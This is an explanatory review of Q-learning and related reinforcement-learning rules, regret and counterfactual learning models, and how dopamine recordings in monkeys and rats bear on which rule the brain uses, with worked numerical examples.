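# Q-learning, regret and the brain: does reinforcement learning explain how people and animals choose?

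## Q-learning, its rivals, and the parts of the brain they are matched to

Q-learning is a method of learning by trial and error. The learner estimates how much reward each action in each situation will bring in the long run, and corrects an estimate whenever the results differ from it. Christopher Watkins devised the method in the late 1980s, while he was a researcher at the Philips laboratories in England. It became a standard tool of reinforcement learning, the field that studies how machines and animals can learn from reward and punishment alone. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have proposed that brains learn in much the same way, with the chemical messenger dopamine carrying the corrections. In the 2000s, some of them added that people also learn from rewards they could have had but missed, and linked this to regret.

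The question is whether a simple algorithm can explain how a person comes to prefer one deck of cards to another, or how a monkey comes to prefer one lever. The choice of algorithm matters because several closely resemble Q-learning, and many experiments cannot distinguish between them.

Q-learning was connected to the study of animals from the start. Watkins's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), began from behavioural ecology, where biologists calculate the best possible behaviour for an animal by dynamic programming, a technique that finds the best course of action by working out the value of each later situation. The calculation needs full knowledge of how the world responds to each action. Watkins thought it implausible that animals carry it out, and asked how they could learn good behaviour from experience instead. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a short history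 on his web page, he recalls that the idea of working on animals came to him at a conference in 1987, when he interrupted a talk to ask whether the speaker had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that all of that had been done already.

He thought that no one had yet made sense of delayed rewards. In lecture slides also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, Watkins describes a rat on its way to a cup that holds a reward. Half-way there, the rat has received nothing, so why does it not learn that going half-way is worthless, and stop setting out?

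### From the delta rule to Q-learning

The simplest way to learn what something is worth is to start with a guess and move it part of the way toward each new result. This is the delta rule:

V ← V + α (r − V)

V is the current estimate, r is the latest reward, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The arrow means "becomes". The quantity in brackets, reward received minus reward expected, is the reward prediction error. If the estimate is 5, the reward is 10 and α is 0.1, the error is +5 and the new estimate is 5.5. Over many trials the estimate becomes a weighted average of past rewards, in which a reward from k trials before the latest one has weight α(1 − α)^k. Recent rewards therefore count most, and the learner does not have to remember past rewards individually.

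Psychologists had a rule of this form long before Watkins. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed one in 1972 to explain some odd results in animal conditioning, including blocking (Niv, 2009, *Reinforcement learning in the brain*). In a blocking experiment, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and keeps delivering the food, but the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this is because the light already fully predicts the food, which leaves no prediction error for the rat to learn from.

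The rule has two gaps that matter for the brain. It treats each trial as a single unit, so it cannot explain timing within a trial. It also treats rewards and the cues for rewards as different kinds of thing, so it cannot explain why a cue that predicts food can serve as a reward when an animal learns about an earlier cue. For example, people work for money, which is a cue of this kind.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the two computer scientists most responsible for the modern field, closed both gaps by changing what the learner predicts. Instead of the next reward, the learner now estimates the total of all future rewards from its present situation, or state. The value of a state s is the average of

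r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. It follows from this definition that the value of a state equals, on average, the reward obtained there plus γ times the value of the state that comes next. If two successive estimates do not fit together in this way, at least one of them is wrong. The size of the misfit is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

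δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ (read "s prime") is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The update has the same form as before: V(s) ← V(s) + α δ.

This solves the puzzle about the rat. On its first run, the only error occurs at the cup, and it raises the value of the place just before the cup. On later runs, reaching that place produces a positive error before the rat has eaten anything, because the rat has moved from a state of low value to one of higher value. Over repeated runs, value spreads back along the path to the start. The rat does not need a map or a memory of the whole route. Methods that work without such knowledge of how the world is arranged are called model-free.

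State values do not yet tell the rat what to do, however. To use them for choosing, it would have to know which action leads to which state. Watkins avoided this by attaching values to actions. The Q-value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, give an update that amounts to this:

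Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The part in square brackets is again a TD error. The new term is max_b Q(s′, b), the highest current Q-value among the actions b available in the next state. Watkins and Dayan describe it as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from there. It does not depend on what the learner does next. A rat that turns the right way at one junction and then wanders into a dead end at the next still credits the first turn with the best outcome it knows of from the second junction. Computer scientists call such a rule off-policy, because the learner can learn about one way of behaving (always taking the best action) while behaving in another.

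Watkins and Dayan used an imaginary card game to prove that Q-learning's estimates converge on the true optimal values. Each card records one experience (the state, the action, the reward and the next state), and the cards are stacked in order, with the newest on top. To take an action in some state, the player goes down from the top until a card matches both, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the learning rate used for that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with the cards underneath. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps looking. Q-learning's estimates at any moment are exactly the optimal values for this game. As the deck grows, the game becomes more like the real world, so its optimal values approach the real ones.

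The guarantee holds only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state forever, stores the values in a simple table, and shrinks its learning rate over time, slowly enough to correct any early mistake but fast enough for the noise to average out. No animal meets these conditions. Models of behaviour usually keep the learning rate constant, so the estimates never quite settle but can follow changes in the world. The theorem is a reason to think Q-learning is a good design, but it isn't evidence that animals evolved to use it.

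The update also leaves open how the learner picks an action. Always taking the action with the highest Q-value leaves the others untried, and their estimates may be wrong. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe one standard remedy, which is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random other one on a small fraction of occasions. Models of human and animal choice more often use the softmax rule, which economists know as the multinomial logit:

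P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

P(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions. The parameter β (beta) sets how strongly values influence choice. The learner picks at random when β = 0, and nearly always takes the action with the highest value when β is very large. For a given β, the probabilities for two options depend only on the difference between their values. If one is worth 10 and the other 4, a β of about 0.23 makes the learner take the better one 80% of the time. The learner's policy is the full set of these probabilities for every state.

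Q-learning does not require softmax, which is a separate assumption. Watkins remarks in his history that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm", the other half being the control of exploration. A researcher who reports that Q-learning fits an animal's choices has shown that Q-learning and softmax together fit them.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

The neurons that release dopamine in these circuits sit in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They are few, but their fibres spread widely. Many run to the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex that helps to select and learn actions. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, includes the nucleus accumbens; the upper part is the dorsal striatum. Dopamine fibres in the striatum end on the same tiny spines that receive signals from the cortex, so a pulse of dopamine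 could strengthen or weaken the cortical connections that have just been active. Other dopamine fibres reach the frontal cortex, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets. Niv cites imaging studies that link orbitofrontal activity to how much people value an outcome. Collins (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the region appears to help represent the layout of a task, sometimes called a cognitive map.

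Recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys, made in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, were inconsistent with the view, held by many researchers until the 1990s, that dopamine is the brain's signal of reward itself. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a task in which a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days, when the monkey had learned the task, they fired the burst when the light came on and no longer when the juice arrived. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the moment the juice would have arrived.

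A TD error behaves in this way. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, every value is 0 before learning, so the arrival of juice gives an error of δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. After learning, the light raises the predicted value from 0 to 1, which gives an error of +1. The juice then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 because it was already predicted. If no juice comes, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 at the time the juice was due. The burst occurs at the light only if the monkey can't predict the light. If an earlier cue reliably signaled the light, the burst would move to that cue.

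Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had worked out this interpretation a year earlier in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* ("mesencephalic" means "of the midbrain"). They simulated a single unit that received a reward signal and the change in predicted value, and whose output adjusted the predictions. As in the recordings, the unit's burst moved from the reward to the cue. The simulation also reproduced an effect of timing. In some of Schultz's tasks, one light told the monkey which lever to press and a second light told it when. Dopamine neurons did not respond to the second light if it followed the first by exactly one second, but they did if the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. The simulated error showed the same pattern, because a light that comes at an unpredictable moment is always slightly surprising, even if it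 reliably comes.

The model also predicted that when a reward came sooner than usual, the neurons would fire a burst, and their firing would then dip at the time when the reward used to come. Schultz and colleagues report that the neurons did burst when juice arrived half a second early, but the dip appeared only when juice was late. Montague and colleagues had warned that the predicted dip, unlike the burst, depended on their assumption about how the brain marks elapsed time, which was largely a guess. The mismatch therefore counts more against the model's assumption about timing than against the idea of a prediction error.

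The error in both papers uses state values, V, and has no term for the best next action, so it is not the Q-learning error. Montague and colleagues state that they model only the activity of the neurons, and leave aside how the monkey learns which actions to take. Schultz and colleagues do suggest that dopamine could train choices as well as predictions, but for this they cite a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson that set out a different scheme, the actor-critic. The recordings could not have favoured one algorithm over another, because when a state offers only one sensible action, the maximum in the Q-learning rule is just the value of that action, and the rule gives the same error as plain TD learning. In *Choice values*, Niv, Daw and Dayan (2006) complained that the detailed evidence concerned "prediction learning alone", since researchers had rarely recorded from dopamine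 neurons while an animal made a real choice between rewarded options.

### SARSA and the actor-critic

The algorithm most similar to Q-learning is SARSA, which is named after what each update uses: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action.

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA differs from Q-learning only in using Q(s′, a′), the value of the action a′ that the learner takes next, in place of the value of the best action available. It therefore learns what actions are worth given how the learner actually behaves, including its lapses and experiments. Sutton and Barto's textbook shows the difference in its chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, using a small grid world where a learner must walk from one corner to another along the top of a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along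 the edge, which is the best route for a walker who never slips. But the learner still takes occasional random steps, so it sometimes falls. SARSA lowers its values for moves near the edge to account for those falls, so it settles on a longer path further back and scores higher during training. An animal that cannot avoid occasional errors may also be safer with SARSA, even though SARSA does not find the shortest path.

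The actor-critic scheme divides the work. One part, the critic, learns state values by the TD rule above. The other part, the actor, holds a preference for each action in each state, and a rule such as softmax turns the preferences into choice probabilities. The actor learns from the critic's error:

p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + η δ

Here p(s, a) is the preference for action a in state s, η (eta) is the actor's learning rate, and δ is the TD error that follows the action. If an action leads to a better outcome than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. The scheme stores the values of states and the preferences for actions, but not how much reward each action will bring. A theoretical drawback of this division is that actor-critic methods generally lack Q-learning's guarantee of reaching the best policy.

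Neuroscientists liked the actor-critic scheme because it seems to fit the brain's anatomy. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area project to the ventral striatum, and those in the substantia nigra project to the dorsal striatum, so the same kind of error signal could train a critic in the ventral striatum and an actor in the dorsal striatum. Niv reports a 2004 imaging study by John O'Doherty and colleagues that fits this picture. When people passively learned to predict rewards, only activity in the ventral striatum followed a model's prediction errors. When they had to make choices to earn the rewards, activity in the dorsal striatum followed them too. This supports a division between predicting and acting, but it is weaker evidence for an actor-critic in particular, because the dorsal striatum might equally well hold Q-values used for choosing.

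### Where the three rules part

A single choice can show how the rules differ in the prediction error they calculate when options appear. Suppose an animal is waiting for a trial to begin and predicts that the trial will be worth 5. Two options then appear. The animal has learned from long experience that A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and it takes A on 80% of such trials. This time it is going to take B. There is no discounting, and no reward has arrived yet.

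The error is the value of the new situation minus the earlier prediction of 5. Niv and colleagues describe three ways to value the new situation. Q-learning uses the value of the best option, 10, so the error is +5. SARSA uses the value of the option the animal will take, 4, so the error is −1. A critic has no access to individual actions, so it uses the situation's average yield given how often the animal takes each option. That average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so the error is +3.8.

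| | Error when the options appear, if the animal will take B | The same, if it will take A | Later error, when B pays its usual 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| SARSA | −1 | +5 | 0 |
| Actor-critic | +3.8 | +3.8 | −4.8 |

Q-learning and SARSA differ only on trials where the animal takes the worse option, so an experimenter cannot tell which of the two an animal uses if it always takes the better one. Averaging over all trials hides the difference between SARSA and the critic, because SARSA's mean error when the options appear is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = +3.8, the same as the critic's. To separate those two, the researcher has to sort the trials by what the animal went on to choose. SARSA's error of −1 also depends on the animal having already made its choice. If the animal decides half a second after the options appear, a SARSA signal cannot occur until then.

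The errors also add up differently over the trial. The animal expected 5 and got 4, so the trial turned out 1 worse than predicted. SARSA's two errors sum to −1, as do the critic's (3.8 − 4.8), but Q-learning's sum to +5. The difference of 6 is the gap between the values of A and B. It lets Q-learning learn about the best policy from an animal that does not follow it, because the animal's mistake at this point does not affect the value of reaching it.

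The critic's later error trains the actor, which receives −4.8 each time the animal takes B and 10 − 8.8 = +1.2 each time it takes A. The actor therefore keeps shifting toward A as long as the animal continues to choose both options. Niv and colleagues point out that an actor-critic learner cannot keep choosing a worse option indefinitely, whereas a learner that applies softmax to fixed Q-values can choose it 20% of the time for ever. Neurophysiologists have since recorded from dopamine neurons during similar choices, and their results do not all support the same learning rule.

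### What a "Q-learning" fit usually tests

Much of the evidence about human and animal choice comes from a simpler experiment called the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The subject chooses repeatedly among a few options with uncertain payoffs and receives each payoff immediately. The choice on one trial doesn't affect which options appear on the next.

In such a task the trial ends with the payoff. There is no next state to which the choice has led, so the term γ max_b Q(s′, b) is zero, and the Q-learning update shrinks to

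Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]

This is the delta rule, with one estimate per option. SARSA reduces to the same rule, because its next-action term also disappears. If the estimate for B is 4, choosing B gives a reward of 9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.5 under both rules. Choices from this kind of task therefore can't favour Q-learning over SARSA, however many are collected, because the two make identical predictions. An actor-critic model remains distinct because it compares each reward with the average for the situation, not with the estimate for the chosen option.

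Many papers still call this reduced rule "Q-learning". The label is not wrong, since Q-learning reduces to the delta rule in a one-step task, but it can lead readers to take a good fit as support for the full algorithm, even though such a task doesn't test the part that sets Q-learning apart. Collins, by contrast, reserves "delta rule" for when the learner observes only a reward, and introduces Q-learning and SARSA for environments where actions affect what comes next.

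The habit goes back to the founding work on dopamine. Montague and colleagues' 1996 paper included a choice experiment in which a simulated network drew cards from two decks, as did some human subjects in a preliminary study. Each deck's payoff depended on how often the player had drawn from deck A over the last 40 choices, and the payoffs were arranged so that a player who followed the better-paying deck would get stuck at a mixture that earned less than the player could have had. For this task the researchers set the discount factor to zero, which removes future reward from the TD error and leaves the delta rule. The network chose between the decks using a logistic function, the two-option form of softmax. It settled at between 30% and 41% of its draws from deck A, close to the trap, and the human players tended to stay near it too. This striking match supports a short-sighted learner.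 If people were using an algorithm that looked ahead, as Q-learning can, there would have to be another explanation for why they stayed near the trap.

Brain recordings can distinguish the three learning rules better than choices can, even in a one-step task. The worked example above involves only one choice and an immediate payoff, but it separates all three rules because it includes the error when the options appear as well as the correction when the payoff comes. A list of choices and payoffs doesn't show that earlier error. Niv points out that different learning processes can produce similar choices, so neural data may be needed to tell them apart.

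### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that the brain does Q-learning thus contains at least three claims, which could be true or false separately.

The broadest claim is that the brain computes reward prediction errors. All the rules described here, from Rescorla and Wagner's onward, compute such errors, and the monkey recordings of the 1990s are directly relevant to the claim. But the recordings showed only correlations. A neuron may fire in step with an error that another part of the brain has computed and that the brain doesn't use for learning. To show that the signal causes learning, experimenters have to create or suppress it and see whether that changes what the animal learns.

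A narrower claim is that the brain stores action values, which are separate estimates of the reward each action will bring. The brain could compute prediction errors without storing action values, since an actor-critic does so while learning only preferences between actions. Action values and preferences are hard to tell apart in a recording because both rise when an action is well rewarded. They should differ when the reward for the alternative changes. An action that brings a reward of 4 has a value of 4 whether the other option brings 3 or 10, but an actor trained on those two pairs would learn to favour the action in the first case and avoid it in the second. A neuron whose firing follows the action's own reward in both cases is a better candidate for an action value than one whose firing only predicts the animal's choice.

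The narrowest claim is that the brain uses the Q-learning update in particular, which relies on the value of the best next action. Evidence for this must come from tasks with at least two steps, on occasions when the learner does not choose the action it values most. This claim implies the other two but does not follow from them, and much of the evidence that researchers count as support for Q-learning supports only the first or second claim.

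The behaviour may also come from a different process. A person may plan from a model of the task, which needs no stored action values, or may simply remember what happened last time. Collins warns that reinforcement learning models are flexible enough to fit choices that partly depend on working memory, so a researcher who uses one can mistake remembering for the slow adjustment of values.

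## How regret can be written as a learning signal

A reward prediction error compares what a person received with what they expected. Regret compares what they received with what another choice would have brought. Economists gave regret a formula in 1982. Standard theory assumes that people maximise the average utility (subjective worth) of the money they end up with, but there was evidence that they do not always do so. The usual explanation was that maximising utility requires too much calculation. To explain this evidence, David Bell (1982) suggested in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that money alone may not fully describe an outcome. People who learn that the option they rejected would have been better may feel a loss, and may accept less money on average to avoid that feeling.

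Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In its simplest form, the worth of receiving x when the rejected option would have paid y is

m(x, y) = u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y))

Here u(x) is what x would be worth to someone who received it without choosing it. The function R is zero when the two outcomes are equally good, negative when the rejected one was better (regret), and positive when it was worse (which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing). The person averages m over everything that might happen and picks the option with the higher average.

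The formula changes choices only if regret grows faster than the gap between outcomes. Suppose a person chooses between a sure 10 and a one-in-ten chance of 100, and u(x) equals x. If R is half the gap, each option is worth 10 on average, the same as without regret. If R is instead the gap squared, divided by 100, with the sign of the gap, the gamble is worth 17.2 and the sure 10 only 2.8, because missing the 100 would hurt so much. If both options are losses, the person prefers the sure loss to the gamble. The theory can therefore explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

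### Regret and disappointment

Suppose a person turns down a sure 4 to bet on a coin that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails, and the coin lands tails. The person is disappointed because the bet could have paid 10, and may also regret the choice because the other option would have paid 4. If nobody had offered the 4, the person would be just as disappointed but would have no choice to regret. Someone who takes the sure 4 can't be disappointed, since that option always pays 4, but may still feel regret on seeing the coin land heads.

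Most early experiments could not separate regret from disappointment, because researchers had designed them around conventional theory. Loomes and Sugden (1987) designed an experiment to separate the two and reported it in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*.

Steiner and Redish (2012), in *The Road Not Taken*, give the economic definition of disappointment as receiving less value than expected, which learning models already represent as a negative reward prediction error. Regret has no such counterpart in standard Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the action taken. If a learner picks A and then sees what reward B would have given, the rule does not use the information about B. The update does include a term for the best next action, max_b Q(s′, b), but this is a stored estimate from earlier experience, not the observed reward of a rejected option.

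The economists' formula describes how the prospect of regret affects a choice between options whose odds the person already knows. It isn't a learning rule either, because a learning signal has to come after the outcome and change something the learner stores.

### Adding the forgone outcome

The most direct change is to give the unchosen option an update of its own. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, use a pair of delta rules of this kind, with learning rates that can differ between them. With a single learning rate, and with C for the chosen option and U for the unchosen one, the pair is

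Q_C ← Q_C + α (r_C − Q_C)

Q_U ← Q_U + α (r_U − Q_U)

The bracketed term in the lower line is the counterfactual prediction error, which is the forgone outcome minus what the learner expected from the unchosen option. Learning from this error is a small extension of Q-learning. In Watkins and Dayan's card game, it means adding two cards to the deck after each choice instead of one. Q-learning can use the extra card because it is off-policy.

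Sometimes the learner infers the forgone outcome instead of seeing it. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* includes a model for tasks in which one option is good while the other is bad. If the chosen option gives a reward of 1, the model assigns a reward of 0 to the other option, and vice versa. This inference helps only if the two rewards are opposites.

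Another approach keeps the comparison that defines regret. Lohrenz, McCabe and colleagues (2007), in *Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task*, proposed that the brain computes a fictive error alongside the prediction error, and looked for it in people playing an investment game. Chiu, Lohrenz and Montague (2008), in *Smokers' brains compute, but ignore, a fictive error signal*, give its formula for a player who invests a fraction b of a portfolio just before the market rises by a fraction r:

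f = r − b r

A player who invests 40% of their portfolio before the market rises 10% gains 4% but could have gained 10%, so the fictive error is 6% of the portfolio. Chiu and colleagues suggest an actor-critic learner in which the actor receives both the critic's TD error and this fictive error, which acts like a signal from an internal supervisor. They leave open how the actor should balance the two signals.

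For a choice between two options, a simple version subtracts some share κ (kappa) of the fictive error when updating the chosen option:

Q_C ← Q_C + α (r_C − Q_C − κ f)

This changes the values the learner stores. Suppose two options each pay 10 or 0, depending on separate coin tosses. On a quarter of trials the learner gets 0 and misses 10, so the fictive error averages 2.5 however long learning continues, whereas prediction errors average zero once the estimates are right. The stored value of each option therefore settles around 5 − 2.5κ instead of 5. This is the economists' m when regret is proportional to the gap between the missed and obtained payoffs and there is no rejoicing. As in their theory, proportional regret does not change the ranking of the options in the long run. If the learner samples both options enough, the difference between their stored values settles at (1 + κ) times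 the difference between their average payoffs.

The learner can also score each outcome against the forgone one before learning anything from it. Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, set out a model that stores one number for each pair of options, the expected advantage V of one over the other. Counting V from the side of the chosen option, the update is

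V ← V + α [ (r_C − r_U) − V ]

This learner knows how much better one option is than its partner, and has no record of what either pays.

### One trial, four errors

Suppose a learner expects a reward of 3 from one option and 4 from another. It picks the first, perhaps to explore, and receives 2. It then sees that the second would have given 8.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | 2 − 3 | −1 |
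| Counterfactual prediction error | 8 − 4 | +4 |
| Fictive error | 8 − 2 | 6 |
| Relative-value error | (2 − 8) − (3 − 4) | −5 |

With a learning rate of 0.25, the pair of delta rules changes the chosen option's value from 3 to 2.75 and the other's from 4 to 5. The relative learner changes V from −1 to −2.25, which equals 2.75 − 5. Under softmax, the two learners therefore have the same probability of choosing each option next.

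With β set to 1, the learner had a 73% chance of choosing the other option before this trial. The versions then predict the following for the next choice:

| Learner | Chosen option | Other option | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 2.75 | 4 | 78% |
| Update for both options | 2.75 | 5 | 90% |
| Fictive error subtracted, κ = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| Relative value | V = −2.25 | (same V) | 90% |

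All the learners that use the forgone outcome become more likely to switch than standard Q-learning does, and by similar amounts. If people switch after missing a large payoff, that is evidence that they use the forgone outcome, but it doesn't show on its own which calculation they perform.

The predictions diverge if the learner instead expected 10 from the other option and everything else stays the same. The fictive error is still 6, so a learner that uses it still becomes more likely to switch. For a learner with two delta rules, the counterfactual prediction error is now 8 − 10 = −2, so the other option looks a little worse than before. Its lead over the chosen option shrinks from 7 to 6.75, which makes this learner slightly less likely to switch.

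The errors also differ when the choice turns out well. If the chosen option pays 8 and the other would have paid 2, the fictive error is zero, because nothing better was available. The counterfactual prediction error is 2 − 4 = −2, so the learner lowers its estimate of the option it rightly avoided.

Experimenters have to compare options from different training pairs to distinguish a relative learner from one that stores separate values. Klein and colleagues trained people on A, which paid off 60% of the time, against B at 10%, and on C at 80% against D at 70%. When A and C first appeared together, people preferred A, as a relative learner should, since A had paid off 50 percentage points more often than B, while C had paid off only 10 points more often than D. A learner with separate values should have preferred C, which had the higher payoff rate.

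Researchers name these quantities inconsistently. Chiu and colleagues also call their quantity a "fictive prediction error", although it contains no prediction. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* defines a fictive error as the difference between the actual outcome and a counterfactual one, so it covers both regret and relief and can be positive or negative. *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* uses "counterfactual prediction error" when the learner only assumes that the unchosen option would have had the opposite outcome. Computer scientists use "regret" for the total reward a learner loses by not always having taken the best option. A reader who wants to compare two findings has to look up the equations, because +4 and 6 in the example above could appear under the same name.

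### How much weight people give to payoffs they missed

Economists who study games had quantified learning from forgone payoffs before the imaging experiments began. In a repeated game, a player who sees the opponent's move can work out what every other move would have earned. In the Patent Race game, for example, one player has 5 units to invest and the other has 4. The one who invests more wins a prize of 10, and both lose what they invested. If the player with 5 units invests 2 and the opponent invests 3, the first player ends the round with 3 units. Investing 4 would have left that player with 11.

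In theories of choice reinforcement, the payoff of 11 has no effect, since the player never received it. In theories of belief learning, the player keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves, perhaps giving older moves less weight, and favours the strategy that would do best against that mixture. A strategy's expected payoff against that mixture is the average of what it would have earned in those rounds. Belief learning therefore gives the same result as reinforcing every strategy with its payoff, whether or not the player used it.

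Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, built a model that contains both theories as special cases. Each strategy k has an attraction A_k, and a rule such as softmax turns attractions into choices. After round t,

N(t) = ρ N(t−1) + 1

A_k(t) = [ φ N(t−1) A_k(t−1) + w_k π_k(t) ] / N(t)

Here π_k is what strategy k paid or would have paid. The weight w_k is 1 for the strategy the player used and w for all the others. (Camerer and Ho write w as δ, which is unrelated to the TD error.) N measures accumulated experience, ρ (rho) sets how fast old experience fades from it, and φ (phi) sets how fast old attractions fade. When w = 0 and ρ = 0, the model is choice reinforcement, with attractions that can accumulate over rounds. When w = 1 and ρ = φ, it is belief learning.

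The model is close to the delta rule. If ρ = φ and N has reached its steady level, the update becomes

A_k ← A_k + α (w_k π_k − A_k)

with α = 1 − φ. At w = 1 this is the pair of delta rules from before, which takes the other option in the worked trial from 4 to 5. At w = 0.5 the other option moves toward half of its forgone payoff. Half of 8 is 4, so it stays at 4. At w = 0 it falls to 3, whereas standard Q-learning would leave it at 4. A low w is therefore different from a low learning rate for unchosen options. A low learning rate delays the estimate but lets it reach the right value in the end, while a low w holds it below that value for good.

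Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. The estimates of w were generally around 0.5, as if a missed payoff counted about half as much as one received. The fits generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The 1997 working paper of the same title adds that reinforcement models often fitted the initial data better than belief models but predicted new data less well.

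The figure of 0.5 may not describe many individual players. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Implementation of the Experience-Weighted Attraction Model* (Zhang, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) fitted the model to 42 people who played the Patent Race twice. The weight varied widely between people, and with whether they had the larger or the smaller endowment. Zhang and colleagues warn that fitting one set of parameters to everybody can bias the result toward reinforcement. The weight may also change during play. In the model from *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007), players come to ignore forgone payoffs worse than what they got. This version has fewer parameters than the original and predicted behaviour in new games equally well.

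A more serious difficulty is that people playing games also think about each other. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on nine data sets from variants of rock-paper-scissors, with 553 players in all. Experience-weighted attraction and reinforcement learning both did worse than a model in which players estimate how many steps ahead their opponent is reasoning. In games like these, a positive w may partly reflect reasoning about the opponent. Bandit tasks avoid this problem because they have no opponent.

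### Learning from missed rewards without regret

Forgone outcomes are useful to a learner even if it feels nothing. Boorman, Behrens and Rushworth (2011) point out in *Counterfactual Choice and Learning in a Neural Network* that these outcomes provide information about an option without the learner having to choose it. Someone who takes the better of two options on 16 of 20 trials gets only 4 samples of the other. With complete feedback, the same person gets 20 samples of each and never has to give up a reward to explore. The advantage is greatest when payoffs change. If a neglected option improves, a standard Q-learner will not update its estimate of that option until it happens to try it again.

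Boorman and colleagues contrast this with regret, which can bias people toward worse decisions. In their task, people repeatedly chose among pictures of a face, a house and a body, whose chances of paying off drifted independently, and they saw the results for all three. A statistical learner that used every result fitted their choices better than one that used only the results of chosen options, scoring 4,176 against 4,547 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). A delta rule that updated all the options fitted worse than either, at 5,289. People were evidently learning from the options they had not chosen, but the delta rule described this learning poorly.

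Emotion may still be part of the mechanism in people. In *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals* (Gu, Kirk and colleagues, 2013), players used reappraisal, which means changing one's emotional response to a situation by thinking about it differently. When they did, fictive errors had less influence on their investments, while reward prediction errors had as much as before. We would expect this if missed gains influence choices partly through emotion, but it could also happen if reappraisal led the players to pay less attention to what they had missed.

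## What dopamine and striatal neurons signal when animals choose

When an animal sees two options and is about to take the worse one, its dopamine response should reflect the value of the better option under Q-learning, the value of the option it is about to take under SARSA, and the average reward expected in that situation under an actor-critic. Trained animals rarely take the worse option, and until 2006 hardly anyone had recorded from dopamine neurons when they did.

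### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode decisions for future action*, Morris, Nevet and colleagues (2006) taught monkeys that four pictures led to a drink of juice with probabilities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. On most trials the monkey saw a single picture and responded to it. On a few trials scattered among these, it saw two pictures, waited a couple of seconds, and then chose one. The monkeys chose each picture roughly in proportion to its chance of yielding a drink, a habit called probability matching, rather than always choosing the better one. They got less juice this way, but the experimenters could study many choices of the worse picture.

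When a pair of pictures appeared, the dopamine neurons fired a burst of nearly the same size and shape as when the monkey saw only the picture it would go on to choose. For example, if a monkey was going to choose the 25% picture over the 100% one, the burst was, on average, like the burst for the 25% picture alone. This happened within 200 milliseconds, seconds before the monkey could act on its decision. Niv and colleagues concluded that the neurons carry a SARSA error. Morris and colleagues also inferred that another part of the brain makes the decision and passes it on to the dopamine neurons.

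Niv and colleagues did have reservations. The bursts varied much more on two-picture trials than on single-picture trials, perhaps because the monkeys sometimes changed their minds while they waited. They also found it odd that the monkeys still chose the worse picture at all, since after weeks of practice the animals had nothing left to learn about it.

A year later Matthew Roesch, Donna Calu and Geoffrey Schoenbaum reported the opposite pattern in rats. A rat sniffed an odour at a central port and then went to a well on the left or right for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would deliver it, another that only the right one would, and a third left the choice to the rat. The wells differed in how much they gave or how soon, and the experimenters changed these amounts and delays, so the rats had to keep relearning which well was better. On free-choice trials, the first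 response of neurons in the ventral tegmental area reflected the value of the better well, even if the rat then went to the other one, as Q-learning predicts.

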